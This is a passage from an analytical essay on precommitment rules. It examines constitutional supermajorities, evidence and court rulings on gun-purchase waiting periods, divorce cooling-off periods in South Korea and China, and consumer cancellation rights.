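Across the whole sample, Lutz found that countries with harder amendment procedures amended their constitutions less often, and Norway, Sweden, Germany and the United States fit this pattern. He also found that longer constitutions had more amendments.

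In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton questioned whether formal rules predict how often countries amend their constitutions. They showed that researchers' scores for amendment difficulty often differ for the same country. They then tested formal difficulty against "amendment culture", measured by how often a country had amended its previous constitution. In their worldwide data, the earlier rate of amendment predicted the later one, while the formal rule predicted very little.

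Sweden illustrates why a score based on formal rules can mislead. Ruotsi writes that Swedish governments, by long custom, did not pursue constitutional reforms that either the Social Democrats or the Moderates opposed. The law required only a simple majority, but politicians behaved as if they needed a much larger one. Conversely, Austria's parliament needs a two-thirds majority to amend the constitution, as Germany's does, but Elster describes it as cavalier about the constitution, amending it when the court struck down a law. India's parliament has done the same.

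How hard a threshold is to meet also depends on how seats are distributed in parliament. Hungary requires a two-thirds majority for certain important laws outside its constitution. *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (Elster, 1995) lists the electoral law among them. In 2010 the Fidesz party won about 53% of the party-list vote but 68% of the seats. It could then rewrite those laws without support from other parties, and it replaced the whole constitution the following year. El Salvador's governing party was in an even stronger position.

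Ginsburg and Melton's finding is a good reason not to judge a constitution by its text, but it does not show that thresholds are useless. A country whose politicians dislike changing the constitution may both choose a strict rule and seldom attempt amendments, which makes the rule's separate effect hard to see. The number of amendments is also a poor guide to rashness. Germany has amended its constitution more than sixty times, often for routine matters such as dividing tasks between the federation and the states. If the two-thirds rule had prevented one disastrous amendment in that time, the total would be almost the same.

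### Supermajorities that a simple majority can remove

Poland's two-thirds rule for overturning constitutional rulings had little force because a smaller majority could abolish it. Elster's second Polish example is from 1992, when the lower house, the Sejm, was adopting the Little Constitution.

The upper house had proposed amendments to the text. Under the Sejm's rules at the time, such amendments took effect unless two thirds of deputies voted against them. Shortly before the vote, the Sejm changed the rules so that they would fail unless two thirds voted in favour. It then rejected the amendments. An amendment supported by half the deputies would have passed under the first rule and failed under the second. Because the deputies could choose between the rules, neither two-thirds threshold really bound them.

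A more famous rule of this kind, in the United States Senate, requires the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate on most questions, which lets 41 block a bill or, formerly, an appointment. Ending debate on a change to the written rules takes two thirds of the senators voting, but a simple majority can overrule the presiding officer's interpretation of the rules and create a binding precedent. On November 21, 2013, Democrats used this method, by 52 votes to 48, to end the 60-vote requirement for most appointments, but not those to the Supreme Court. On April 6, 2017, Republicans removed that exception by the same margin, and the Senate confirmed Neil Gorsuch to the Court the next day.

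Still, the 60-vote rule had lasted for decades even though 51 senators could have ended it at any time. In January 2022, when Democratic leaders tried to make an exception for a voting-rights bill, two Democratic senators joined the Republicans to defeat the attempt 52 to 48. Senators know they will be in the minority one day, and many like the influence the rule gives each of them. These restraints weaken whenever a party wants something badly enough, as both parties did with judges.

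The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if no other rule would beat it in a vote held under the rule itself (*Choosing How to Choose*, 2000). Suppose 55 senators want to replace the 60-vote rule with a simple majority. They would fail if the change itself needed 60 votes, but they can succeed because it needs only 51.

Constitutions can avoid the problem by protecting the amendment procedure at least as strongly as the rest of their provisions. Sweden's new threshold is part of the constitution, so from April 2027 repealing it will also take an election and the votes of two thirds of the members. Canada goes further by requiring the consent of the federal parliament and every province to change the amendment procedure, while most other amendments need the federal parliament and two thirds of the provinces, representing at least half the population.

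### California's two-thirds budget

For decades, California's constitution required a two-thirds vote in each house to pass the annual budget. The Democrats usually controlled the legislature but fell short of two thirds, so they needed a few Republican votes each year. Defenders of the rule said it restrained spending and forced the parties to compromise.

Delay did not preserve the existing arrangement here, because the old budget expired on June 30 even if the legislature had not agreed on a new one. In July 2009, with the parties deadlocked over a huge deficit, the state ran short of cash and began paying some of its bills with IOUs, eventually issuing about $2.6 billion of them. In 2010 the governor signed the budget on October 8, a hundred days into the financial year and later than ever before.

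The rule also made the last few votes very valuable. In February 2009 the Republican senator Abel Maldonado supplied the deciding vote for a budget deal that included tax increases. In return, the legislature agreed to hold a referendum on his plan for open primaries, in which candidates of all parties compete on one ballot. The plan had nothing to do with the deficit. Elster cites Richard Posner's argument that supermajorities save money because interest groups have less reason to lobby for laws that are unlikely to pass. California's experience suggests that this saving disappears when a bill has to pass every year, because the legislators whose votes complete the supermajority can demand concessions.

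In November 2010, voters lowered the threshold for passing the budget to a simple majority but kept two thirds for tax increases. Over the next decade, the state had a budget in place at the start of every financial year. The lower threshold was not the only reason. The same measure stopped legislators' pay for each day the budget was late, the economy recovered, and in 2012 the Democrats won two thirds of both houses, enough to pass a budget under the old threshold.

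A device in Aidt and Giovannoni's model might have kept some protection for California's minority with fewer drawbacks. A group may insist on a stricter voting rule only a fixed number of times, so it has an incentive to save its objections for the proposals that would hurt it most. California's Republicans faced no such limit and could withhold their votes every summer.

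## Waiting periods for buying a gun

American states have adopted and dropped waiting periods for gun buyers often enough for researchers to measure the results. The buyer pays and then waits, typically two to seven days, before taking the gun home. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) counts 44 states (including the District of Columbia) that had such a rule for handguns at some time between 1970 and 2014.

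A wait could save lives in three ways. Someone who wants a gun because he is furious or suicidal may feel differently by the time he can collect it. Or he may still be angry but the occasion may have passed, for example because the person he meant to shoot has left town. Finally, the prospect of waiting may deter someone who wants a gun only for tonight from ordering one. Only the first depends on passion fading, and figures on deaths can't separate it from the other two. Laboratory experiments can at least test whether people decide differently after a delay.

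### Anger in the laboratory

Most experiments on cooling off use the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A player who turns down two euros out of ten gives up two euros to punish the other player, and economists often attribute this to anger at an unfair offer.

In *Let Me Sleep on It*, Grimm and Mengel (2011) made some players wait about ten minutes before answering an offer. Players who waited accepted between 60% and 80% of low offers, while those who answered at once accepted fewer than 20%.

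Longer delays have had less effect. Bosman, Sonnemans and Zeelenberg (2001), in *Emotions, Rejections, and Cooling Off in the Ultimatum Game*, found no effect from a one-hour delay. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2015), in *Cooling Off in Negotiations*, ran a large online experiment with a 24-hour delay, in which some participants played for cash and others for tickets in a lottery with several large prizes. The delay reduced rejections in the lottery group. Those playing for cash rejected more offers to begin with and still did after the delay.

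If rejections came from anger that faded steadily, as in the half-life illustration, a day should calm people more than ten minutes does. Perhaps some players reject low offers on principle, which a delay won't change. Others may get angry again when they return to the same insulting offer. A gun buyer whose wife has just left him could also get angry again, since he will have plenty of reminders during the week. The experiments show that a short delay sometimes changes a decision made in anger, but because their stakes are so small, they offer little guidance on how long a gun buyer should wait.

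### Homicides and state laws

Luca and colleagues recorded every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change over the same years in other states, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if gun homicides fell by 20% in the first group and by 5% in the second, they would attribute roughly 15 percentage points of the fall to the law. This comparison controls for anything constant about a state, such as a tradition of hunting, and for anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a national crime wave. The researchers also adjusted for background-check laws, income, poverty, alcohol consumption and the make-up of the population.

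They found that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 a year in an average state. The margin of error puts the reduction between about 5% and 28%. Homicides by other means hardly changed, so would-be killers apparently did not switch to other weapons. This also makes it less likely that violence of every kind was falling in those states for some other reason.

A state may still adopt a waiting period at the same time as other measures against gun crime. The Brady Act, which took effect in February 1994, partly avoids this problem because Congress imposed it on states that had not chosen it. The act required background checks on people buying handguns from licensed dealers, and a five-day wait to allow time for them. Nineteen states got a new waiting period as a result. The federal wait ended in November 1998, when an instant check replaced it. Luca and colleagues again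 estimated a 17% fall in gun homicides when they used only data from 1990 to 1998.

The Brady Act introduced background checks and waiting periods together in these states, so separating their effects depends largely on eight other states that got the check but no new wait, mostly because they had an instant-check system or already made buyers wait. Without an adjustment for background checks, the estimated fall is only about 10%, and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. An earlier study of the act, Ludwig and Cook (2000), found no effect on homicides. Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently from Ludwig and Cook, after looking up which states actually had a new wait or a new check. Their classification looks more accurate, but a result that depends on it is not very robust.

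An effect of 17% is also surprisingly large, because a wait at a gun shop directly affects only killings with guns just bought there. *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (Alper and Glaze, 2019) reports a survey of American prisoners in which about 90% of those who had a gun during their offence had not got it from a retail source. Killers may differ from other prisoners, and a wait may reduce the number of guns that are later passed on or sold on the street. Even so, the true effect seems more likely to be in the lower half of the margin of error than in the upper half.

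### Suicides

Suicide seems a better target for a waiting period, because a suicidal crisis can be short and attempts with a gun are usually fatal. When Maine's legislature debated a 72-hour wait in 2024, the state's psychiatric association cited a study of survivors of serious suicide attempts. According to the First Circuit federal appeals court's ruling on that law, *Beckwith v. Frey* (2026), 70% of the survivors said they had attempted suicide less than an hour after thinking of it.

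This supports the idea that the impulse is brief, but it doesn't show that a waiting period would stop many people from acting on it. Someone who acts within the hour will normally use whatever is at hand, and may not have time to visit a gun shop even where there is no wait. The people most likely to benefit have no gun at home and are in a crisis that lasts long enough for them to buy one, but not much longer.

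Some buyers are still suicidal after a long wait. *Mortality among Recent Purchasers of Handguns* (Wintemute et al., 1999) followed more than 238,000 people who bought a handgun in California in 1991, when the state had a 15-day waiting period. In the first week after they took the gun home, their rate of suicide by gun was 57 times that of the general population. The wait may still have saved others who never came back for the gun.

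Luca and colleagues first estimated that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by 7% to 11%. This estimate relies on the assumption that suicide rates in states with and without a waiting period would otherwise have moved in parallel. If a state's rate was already falling relative to other states, that decline would be wrongly attributed to the law. To guard against this, they reran the analysis with a separate linear trend for each state.

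The homicide result held up fairly well in this test, with estimated falls of between 12% and 18%. But the estimated fall in gun suicides shrank to between 1% and 4%, suicides by other means rose by about 5%, and total suicides did not fall. Including separate trends can remove part of a real effect, particularly one that builds up gradually, so the second analysis isn't necessarily the right one. Still, the study is weak evidence that waiting periods prevent suicide, because its suicide estimates depend so heavily on whether separate trends are included.

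### Buyers near a state border

Arnold and Priestley (2025), in *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?*, studied suicides by county from 1991 to 2019, adjusting for other state gun laws. Waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by about 2%, according to *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026), a summary of the study by ICPSR, an American data archive. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period.

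One would expect that pattern if some people near a border avoid the wait by getting a gun in the neighboring state. It is also evidence that the law itself has an effect. If waiting periods had merely coincided with better mental health care, suicides should have fallen about as much near the border as elsewhere in the state.

Waiting periods may become easier to avoid. Federal law has long barred people from buying a handgun directly from a dealer in another state, and requires the sale to go through a dealer in the buyer's home state. On September 18, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held this ban unconstitutional in *Elite Precision Customs v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives*. If other courts agree, a state's waiting period may protect few people who live within an hour's drive of a state without one. Arnold and Priestley's results already suggest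 that a national or regional rule would work better than the current mix of state laws.

### Why the estimates differ

The largest recent estimate comes from Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* They used county records from 1959 to 2019 to compare ten states that adopted a waiting period with thirteen that never did. They used the counties without a waiting period to predict what the gun suicide rate would have been in the other counties if those had not adopted one. The actual rate was lower than predicted by 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people, or 12%. In a separate set of states that repealed their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5%.

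| Study | Change in gun suicides | Change in other suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, first analysis | Down 7–11% | No clear change |
| Luca and colleagues, with state trends | Down 1–4% | Up about 5% |
| Arnold and Priestley | Down about 5% | Not given separately; all suicides down about 2% |
| Hadah and colleagues, adoption | Down 12% | Up 0.6% |
| Hadah and colleagues, repeal | Up 4.5% | Up 12.6% |

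Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a waiting period. Several states require a permit to buy a handgun, and getting one takes time. Luca and colleagues count many of these permit systems as waiting periods, while Hadah and colleagues count only explicit waits. Nebraska introduced a permit system with a two-day delay in 1991, so Luca and colleagues classify it as a state with a waiting period, and Hadah and colleagues classify it as a state that never had one. Using states with permit delays as examples of states without a wait would tend to understate the effect of waiting periods.

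The studies also cover different years and laws. Legislatures often pass gun laws in batches, so a waiting period may take effect alongside background checks or safe-storage rules. Hadah and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may include the effect of such measures. Early adopters may also have already had higher suicide rates or been changing in other ways.

The last row of the table shows that suicides without a gun rose by 12.6%, nearly three times as much as suicides with one. Repealing a gun waiting period should have little effect on deaths by hanging or poisoning, so something else was probably raising suicides in the states that repealed their laws. It may account for the rise in gun suicides too.

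Some of the reported figures for particular groups can't be right. Hadah and colleagues report that gun suicides among white people fell by 14.4 per 100,000. If white people made up 70% of the population, this alone would have lowered the overall rate by about 10 per 100,000, not 0.92. They also report a 40% fall among people aged 55 and over, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. They say Donohue, Cai and Ravi found in 2023 that the benefit was concentrated among younger people, which is easier to explain, since older people are more likely to have a gun already.

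Hadah and colleagues also estimate that waiting periods prevent about 3,000 deaths a year. But 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people comes to about 3,000 only when applied to all 330 million or so Americans, and only about a dozen states have waiting periods. The figure is therefore closer to the number of deaths that waiting periods might prevent if every state had one than to the number that existing laws prevent.

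Evidence on whether people switch to other suicide methods is mixed but fairly encouraging. Guns account for just over half of American suicides, so if nobody switched, a 5% fall in gun suicides would reduce total suicides by a little under 3%. Arnold and Priestley's estimate of a 2% reduction in the total suggests that most people who didn't use a gun because of a waiting period did not kill themselves another way. The 0.6% rise in other suicides after adoption also suggests little switching. The main evidence that people do switch is the second analysis by Luca and colleagues.

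In January 2026 the research organisation RAND (2026) published the last planned edition of its review of gun policy research, which covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition. RAND is now more confident that requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce homicides, but it announced no similar advance on waiting periods. A permit system also delays the purchase, but it screens the buyer too, and the screening may matter more. RAND also reports that household gun ownership is associated with 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states. A waiting period does not affect guns already in the house, which limits how much it can achieve.

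Taken together, the studies make a reduction in gun suicides of around 5% more plausible than either zero or 12%. The estimated effect on homicides is larger and passed more checks within its own study, but it is harder to reconcile with where criminals get their guns.

### People who have no need to cool off

A waiting period applies to everyone, and most buyers are neither suicidal nor planning to kill anyone. Samuel Ortega, a retired police officer in New Mexico, tried to buy a handgun on May 15, 2024, the day the state's seven-day waiting period took effect. He passed the background check at once but still had to wait a week. He already owned several guns he could have used if he had been in a dangerous state of mind. In Maine, Nancy Coshow had to make an eighty-mile drive twice in three days, once to buy a handgun and once to collect it.

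The simplest response would be to exempt people who can show that they already own a gun. This should lead to few extra deaths, because the wait does little to protect them. Hadah and colleagues suggest that an owner in a crisis may buy another gun, but they offer no direct evidence for this. An exemption would be harder to run where the state keeps no record of who owns guns.

People who need protection have a stronger complaint, because a week's delay may leave them defenceless when the danger is greatest. Andrea Beckwith, who sued Maine over its waiting period, runs a school that teaches self-defence to victims of domestic violence and helps women facing immediate threats to arm themselves. The Maine Coalition to End Domestic Violence told legislators that advocates advise victims against getting a gun, because an abuser is more likely to use it against them than they are to use it successfully.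 It also said it could keep victims safe during the three-day wait. But the comparison of risks is an average, and a particular woman may have good reason to think her case is different.

Someone planning an attack could exploit an exemption for people in danger by claiming to be afraid. New Mexico had no such exemption, although it did exempt people with a permit to carry a concealed weapon. Maine officials interpret their state's law as not covering loans or rentals, so both people in danger and people who are suicidal can borrow a gun immediately.

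### Ortega v. Grisham

Ortega and another buyer, Rebecca Scott, sued New Mexico, arguing that the wait violated the Second Amendment right "to keep and bear Arms". On August 19, 2025, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Mexico and five other western states, ruled for them by two votes to one in *Ortega v. Lujan Grisham*. The majority held that the law was probably unconstitutional and that the plaintiffs were entitled to an order blocking it while the case continued.

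Under the Supreme Court's 2022 test, a court first asks whether the Second Amendment's text covers what a law restricts. If it does, the government must show that the law fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. The majority reasoned that a right to keep a gun is useless without a right to get one. It compared the wait to a one-week cooling-off period before publishing a news story, which no American court would allow. But the judges conceded in a footnote that courts had accepted waits for abortions, assisted suicide and marriage licences, and many states make couples wait for a divorce.

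New Mexico's best historical parallel was with old laws that barred drunk people from carrying or using guns. Elster counts drunkenness among the passions, and the restriction lasted only as long as the drunkenness. The majority answered that those laws applied only to people who were actually drunk, whereas a waiting period treats every buyer as dangerous. This describes the burden fairly but leaves out the reason for it, which is that a shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is drunk but may have no way of telling that he is suicidal.

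The majority also found that early American waiting periods were meant to give officials time to check buyers rather than to let buyers cool off. California introduced the first, a one-day wait, in 1923. Until the 1990s, according to the court, no state made buyers wait longer than a check required, so the cooling-off period is too recent to count as a tradition.

The majority acknowledged that New Mexico had produced evidence that waiting periods save lives, but said that the injury to constitutional rights across the state outweighed it. Judge Scott Matheson dissented. He estimated that the waiting period would probably save about 37 lives a year, according to local radio station KANW's *Federal appeals court bars New Mexico’s 7-day waiting period for gun purchases* (2025). That would be about 7% of the state's 550 gun deaths in 2022.

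Matheson's main legal objection was that the same court had, the year before, upheld Colorado's minimum age of 21 for buying a gun. That law makes an 18-year-old wait three years, a far heavier burden than a week. The majority replied that youth, like drunkenness, is a specific reason to worry about a particular buyer.

New Mexico asked the full Tenth Circuit to rehear *Ortega v. Grisham* (2025), and the court refused on December 22, 2025. Only two judges wanted a rehearing. One of them, Richard Federico, wrote that the panel had contradicted the Colorado decision and left lower courts with two conflicting precedents. He added that, as far as he could tell, the court had never before struck down a gun law under the Second Amendment.

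The ruling puts a restraint on legislatures ahead of a restraint on gun buyers. The Second Amendment, which dates from 1791 and is very hard to change, now prevents a state legislature from imposing a week's delay that the amendment's framers had no occasion to consider. George Mason's objection to binding future legislatures applies here too, although supporters of the ruling would say that the amendment exists to protect a right from the legislature of the day.

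Courts elsewhere have disagreed. In April 2026 three judges in the First Circuit, which covers Maine, unanimously found the state's 72-hour wait likely constitutional. They decided the case at the first step of the Supreme Court's test, accepting that a short delay in delivery is a condition on the sale of guns and not a restriction on keeping or carrying them. The Supreme Court declined in October to hear an appeal, so Maine's law remains in force while the lawsuit continues (Edwards, 2026, *Supreme Court Turns Away Challenge to Maine's Waiting Period Law*).

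New Mexico did not take its own loss to the Supreme Court. In November 2026, its attorney general agreed to a broad order against enforcing the waiting period (Edwards, 2026, *New Mexico AG Agrees to Broad Injunction Against Gun Waiting Period*). A federal court had halted the law by November 24 (Edwards, 2026, *New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court*).

Colorado, which is bound by the same appeals court, has argued that its own three-day wait is different. *Colorado Makes Arguments Defending Waiting Period in Court* (Knighton, 2026) describes an August hearing at which the state's lawyer pointed out that federal law already allows three days for a background check. If that argument succeeds, states could still require a wait of a few days, provided it matched the time allowed for a check.

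## Waiting periods for divorce and cancellation rights for purchases

Under a waiting period, a decision takes effect only if the person confirms it, so a gun buyer who changes his mind during the wait need not return to the shop. A cancellation right leaves the decision in force unless the person reverses it. Someone who regrets signing a contract for new windows, for example, must tell the seller within a few days. The divorce laws of South Korea and China use waiting periods, and most consumer laws use cancellation rights.

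The difference matters because people often fail to act even when they know what they want. Suppose 100 people make a decision, 20 of them change their minds within a week, and a quarter of those who must take a further step fail to take it. If the rule requires confirmation, 20 of the 80 who still want to go ahead fail to confirm, so 40 decisions are abandoned although only 20 people changed their minds. If it requires cancellation, 5 of the 20 who changed their minds fail to cancel, so only 15 decisions are abandoned. A fall in completed divorces is therefore likely to overstate how many couples reconsidered, while a count of cancelled contracts is likely to understate how many buyers did.

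### South Korea's courts adopt a wait

Until the mid-2000s, South Korean couples who agreed to divorce could do so within a day, and sometimes within hours. In March 2005 the Seoul Family Court began requiring a one-week wait after filing, which it later extended to three weeks. Judges elsewhere could choose whether to do the same, and about 46 of the country's 54 divorce courts had done so by May 2008. A national law that took effect in June 2008 requires couples with minor children to wait three months and others to wait one month, but judges may shorten or waive the wait in cases such as domestic violence.

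South Korea's statistics agency attributed much of a long decline in divorces to the waiting period. *Divorces down 2.2% to 114,300 in 2011* (Kim, 2012) reports that the annual total fell from a record 166,000 in 2003 to 114,300 in 2011. But most of that decline came before the national law, and the peak came before the Seoul court acted, so something else was clearly reducing divorces too.

Courts adopted waiting periods at different times, which allows a better test. *Projection Bias in Divorce* (Lee, 2010) compared monthly divorces in each court's district before and after it adopted a wait, using courts that had not yet done so as a comparison. Completed divorces fell by about 5%. Filings did not change significantly, except for a rise of about 4% in the two months before a wait began, apparently because some couples hurried to avoid it. The published version, *The Impact of a Mandatory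 Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (Lee, 2013), also reports fewer divorces and no significant change in filings.

Some of the drop is only postponement. Lee's estimates imply a drop of about 11% in the month a court introduced its wait, when many couples who had filed could not yet complete their divorces. The drop was about 4% over the next six months and 3% after that. The last two figures better indicate how many divorces the wait prevented.

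Lee also reports that the national law, with its three-month wait, cut divorces by about 20%. This figure is much less reliable, because the data stop in December 2008. A couple with children who filed in July could not divorce before October, so such couples could not appear in about half of the months of data after the law took effect. The whole 20% could be couples who were still waiting. Korea's annual total fell to about 116,500 in 2008 and returned to about 124,000 in 2009, as one would expect if many divorces had only been postponed to the next year.

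To explain the smaller, lasting effect, Lee argues that couples file in a bad moment because they expect to go on feeling the same way. Economists call this mistake projection bias, and it closely resembles the hot-cold empathy gap. Couples filed as often as before and then dropped out, which suggests that they changed their minds. If they had stayed married because the wait made divorce more burdensome, Lee reasons, they would have foreseen the burden and filed less often. He adds that the effect was largest in August, when Korea is hottest and tempers may be shortest, and absent in winter.

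The argument from filings is reasonable but not decisive. Filing is easy, and a couple may not foresee how hard it will be to return together weeks later. The seasonal pattern is even weaker evidence, because Lee had to split a modest effect into twelve imprecise monthly estimates.

Wie and Kim (2015), in *Between Calm and Passion*, offer stronger evidence. They estimate that the wait reduced completed divorces by about 9%, with no sign of the effect fading, and find that more couples cancelled their filings. Couples who had already lived apart, or who had a conclusive reason to divorce, did not respond to the wait. If it worked only as an obstacle, it should have stopped some of these couples too, though they may have been determined enough to get past any obstacle. The wait delayed their divorces by weeks or months without any benefit.

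### China's 30 days

China introduced a similar rule on January 1, 2021, in article 1077 of its new Civil Code. It applies when both spouses agree to divorce and register the divorce at a government office without going to court. Zhang and Zhang say in *The divorce cooling-off period in China* that simple registration had made rash divorces increasingly common. Now either spouse can withdraw the application within 30 days of filing. If neither does, both must return in person during the following 30 days to collect the divorce certificate. If either spouse fails to appear, the application lapses.

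Registered divorces fell by more than 40% in the first year. The 2020 figure in the table comes from Hedgeye's *NewsWire* (2022), an investors' newsletter that cites the ministry responsible. The 2021 figures come from the Ministry of Civil Affairs' statistical bulletin, *2021 年民政事业发展统计公报*. *China records 6.1m marriage registrations in 2024* (Cheng, 2025) gives the registered total for 2024 and its growth since 2023. *China's tally of marriage registrations down in 2024* (Lokmat Times, 2025) gives the total including divorces granted by courts. *China Q1 marriages fall to 1.697 million; divorces edge down* (Li, 2026) covers 2025.

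| Year | Registered divorces (millions) | Divorces through courts (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.7 | about 0.6 |
| 2021 | 2.14 | 0.70 |
| 2023 | about 2.59 | – |
| 2024 | 2.62 | about 0.89 |
| 2025 | 2.74 | – |

The fall of nearly 1.6 million divorces between 2020 and 2021 overstates the rule's effect, for several reasons. One is that couples rushed to divorce before the deadline. *China Tried to Slow Divorces by Making Couples Wait. Instead, They Rushed* (Chen and Wee, 2021) reports more than a million filings in the last quarter of 2020, 13% more than a year earlier, or about 120,000 extra. If all of those extra couples would otherwise have divorced in 2021, the rush raised the 2020 total and lowered the 2021 total by that number, which accounts for up to 240,000 of the fall.

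The wait also prevented registry divorces for most of January 2021, because nobody who applied under the new rule could finish until a month later. At the 2020 pace, about 300,000 couples would have divorced in that month. This helps explain the 72% drop from the previous quarter that Sixth Tone's *‘Cool-Off Period’ Greatly Lowered Divorce Rate, China Says* (2021) reported for the first quarter, when only 296,000 couples divorced. Finally, court divorces rose by roughly 100,000 at most in 2021. All these factors together account for around 650,000 of the missing divorces and leave about 900,000 unaccounted for.

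The new rule almost certainly prevented or delayed a large number of divorces. Hedgeye's writer suspected that the drop was mainly due to the economy, since couples often postpone divorce when money is short. But China's economy grew strongly in 2021, and an economic cause would hardly have taken hold so abruptly in January. A shortage of new marriages doesn't explain the sudden drop either. The Fujian Bureau of Statistics recorded about half as many marriages in the province in 2020 as in 2013, yet registered divorces rose from 65,000 to 93,000 over the same years, then fell to 55,000 in 2021.

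It is harder to say how many divorces the 30-day rule prevented permanently. By 2025 registered divorces were 28% above their 2021 level, though still about a quarter below the 2020 level. In the first quarter of 2026 they fell slightly to 622,000, from 630,000 a year earlier. Some of the recovery may have come from couples who abandoned their applications in 2021 and later applied again. Other couples probably went to court, where the rule does not apply. Courts handled about a quarter of all divorces in 2024, up from roughly a seventh in 2020.

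National totals can't show what happened to any particular couple. They include divorces but not applications, so they also can't show whether fewer couples applied or more of them dropped out, a comparison Lee was able to make in Korea.

### When one spouse still wants to leave

Either spouse can stop a Chinese divorce alone, so a lapsed application is poor evidence that the couple has made up. If each spouse independently has a 10% chance of backing out during the wait, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, but the chance that both do is only 1%. In 18 of every 19 abandoned divorces, one spouse would still want to leave. Spouses influence each other, so the true share must be lower, but it could easily be more than half.

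If either spouse can withdraw during a month-long waiting period, a reluctant husband can agree to divorce, then threaten to withdraw unless his wife gives up the flat or accepts less money for the children. If he is violent, she may also have to live with him for another month after telling him that she is leaving.

Chinese officials answered this objection by noting that a victim of violence can sue for divorce without the 30-day wait. But a lawsuit can take months, and judges often refuse a first petition. Korea's exemption is more direct, though it still depends on a victim telling a judge about the violence and being believed.

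Mostow (2025), in *How "Cooling Off" Periods Endanger The Vulnerable*, makes a similar case against laws in American states that require couples to live apart before a no-fault divorce, in which neither spouse has to prove wrongdoing. She argues that these laws endanger abused spouses and that the claim that they promote reconciliation or deter impulsive divorces lacks empirical support. The Korean studies provide some support for a wait of a few weeks after filing, but that is a much lighter requirement than compulsory separation. Nobody has weighed the possible benefits of waiting against the danger to abused spouses, since the Korean studies count divorces and filings but not injuries.

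Long waits have another drawback. Wong (2021), in *Can't Wait Any Longer?*, found that when American states cut their waiting periods to a year and a half or less, older people became more likely to remarry. A new marriage may be the main way for an older woman left poor by divorce to recover financially, so a prolonged wait could do her lasting harm.

The most common complaint is that most couples have already thought about divorce. A commentary in China Hands, *For better or worse one extra step to divorce* (2021), objected that the majority were "unnecessarily trapped" for an extra month because of the few who decide rashly. But a wait can also help people who don't change their minds. A counsellor quoted in the state newspaper China Daily's *Couples seeking divorce given some breathing space* (2021) described a client who asked for help about ten times during the 30 days and divorced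 anyway. Her case would count as a failure if the rule were judged by divorce totals, but the woman said afterwards that the delay had let her end the marriage decently instead of chaotically.

### The right to cancel a purchase

Consumer cooling-off rules began as a defence against door-to-door salesmen, who could wear people down at home. Britain passed a law in 1964, and American states soon copied it. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, traces how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, came to give buyers three business days to cancel most sales made at home.

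Legislators considered requiring buyers to confirm their decisions. In 1968 Representative Cahill proposed that lenders taking a borrower's home as security disclose the terms three days before the deal. The House adopted this waiting period, but negotiators from the two chambers replaced it with a right to cancel within three days after the deal, without explaining the change in their report. A model law of 1970 would have gone further and left doorstep buyers under no obligation unless they confirmed in writing. Lenders and salesmen had obvious reasons to prefer a rule that bound buyers unless they cancelled.

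Buyers almost never use their right to cancel a purchase within three days. In 2010 Sovern's assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors. Only 200 answered the questions, and 155 of those gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Of these 155, 35% said that no customer had ever cancelled within three days, and another 29% put the rate below 1%. Shoppers returned nearly 9% of what they bought from American shops in 2012. However, goods that a buyer has taken home are easier to judge than a roof that has not yet been built.

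The businesses willing to talk may have been the more honest ones, with fewer dissatisfied customers. But a 1981 FTC survey of more than 1,400 consumers also found nobody who had used the rule. An Australian study by Deakin University found that test subjects almost never cancelled, even when cancelling might have been in their interest, according to The New Daily's *‘Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us’* (2016).

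Satisfied customers are part of the explanation, since 78% of the buyers in the 1981 survey were very satisfied with what they had bought. Sovern suggests several others:

- **Ignorance.** Among sellers who relied on the written notice alone, 53% had never had a cancellation, against 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller kept quiet because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation."
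- **Attachment.** People value things more once they own them. In one experiment, researchers handed out mugs and chocolate bars at random, and about nine people in ten refused to swap whichever they had received.
- **Inertia.** Cancelling takes effort, and people tend to leave things as they are. They also dislike admitting to themselves that they made a mistake.
- **Timing.** In the 1981 survey, 82% of buyers received the goods after the three days had passed, so they had to judge a product they had not seen.

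Sovern's most useful result is the comparison of written and spoken notice, because if buyers could never overcome attachment and inertia, it would make no difference how they learned of the right to cancel. The comparison isn't an experiment, though, and sellers who choose to mention the right aloud may differ in other ways from those who don't. Even among the sellers who mentioned it, only 43% reported that at least 1% of customers cancelled.

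A cancellation right that people seldom use can do harm if it encourages them to buy. A hesitant customer, who could have avoided the purchase by doing nothing, may sign because he expects to cancel later and then fail to do so. The Australian researchers found that salespeople used the cooling-off period this way, to press people into purchases they did not need. Of the American sellers who answered the question, 31% thought the right made customers more willing to buy.

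Sovern has since also offered a more charitable explanation for why so few customers cancel. He told Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that sellers may now offer better deals because they fear losing the sale. This is possible, but sellers should have little fear of cancellations if hardly any customers cancel. Sovern also pointed out that the rule costs businesses very little.

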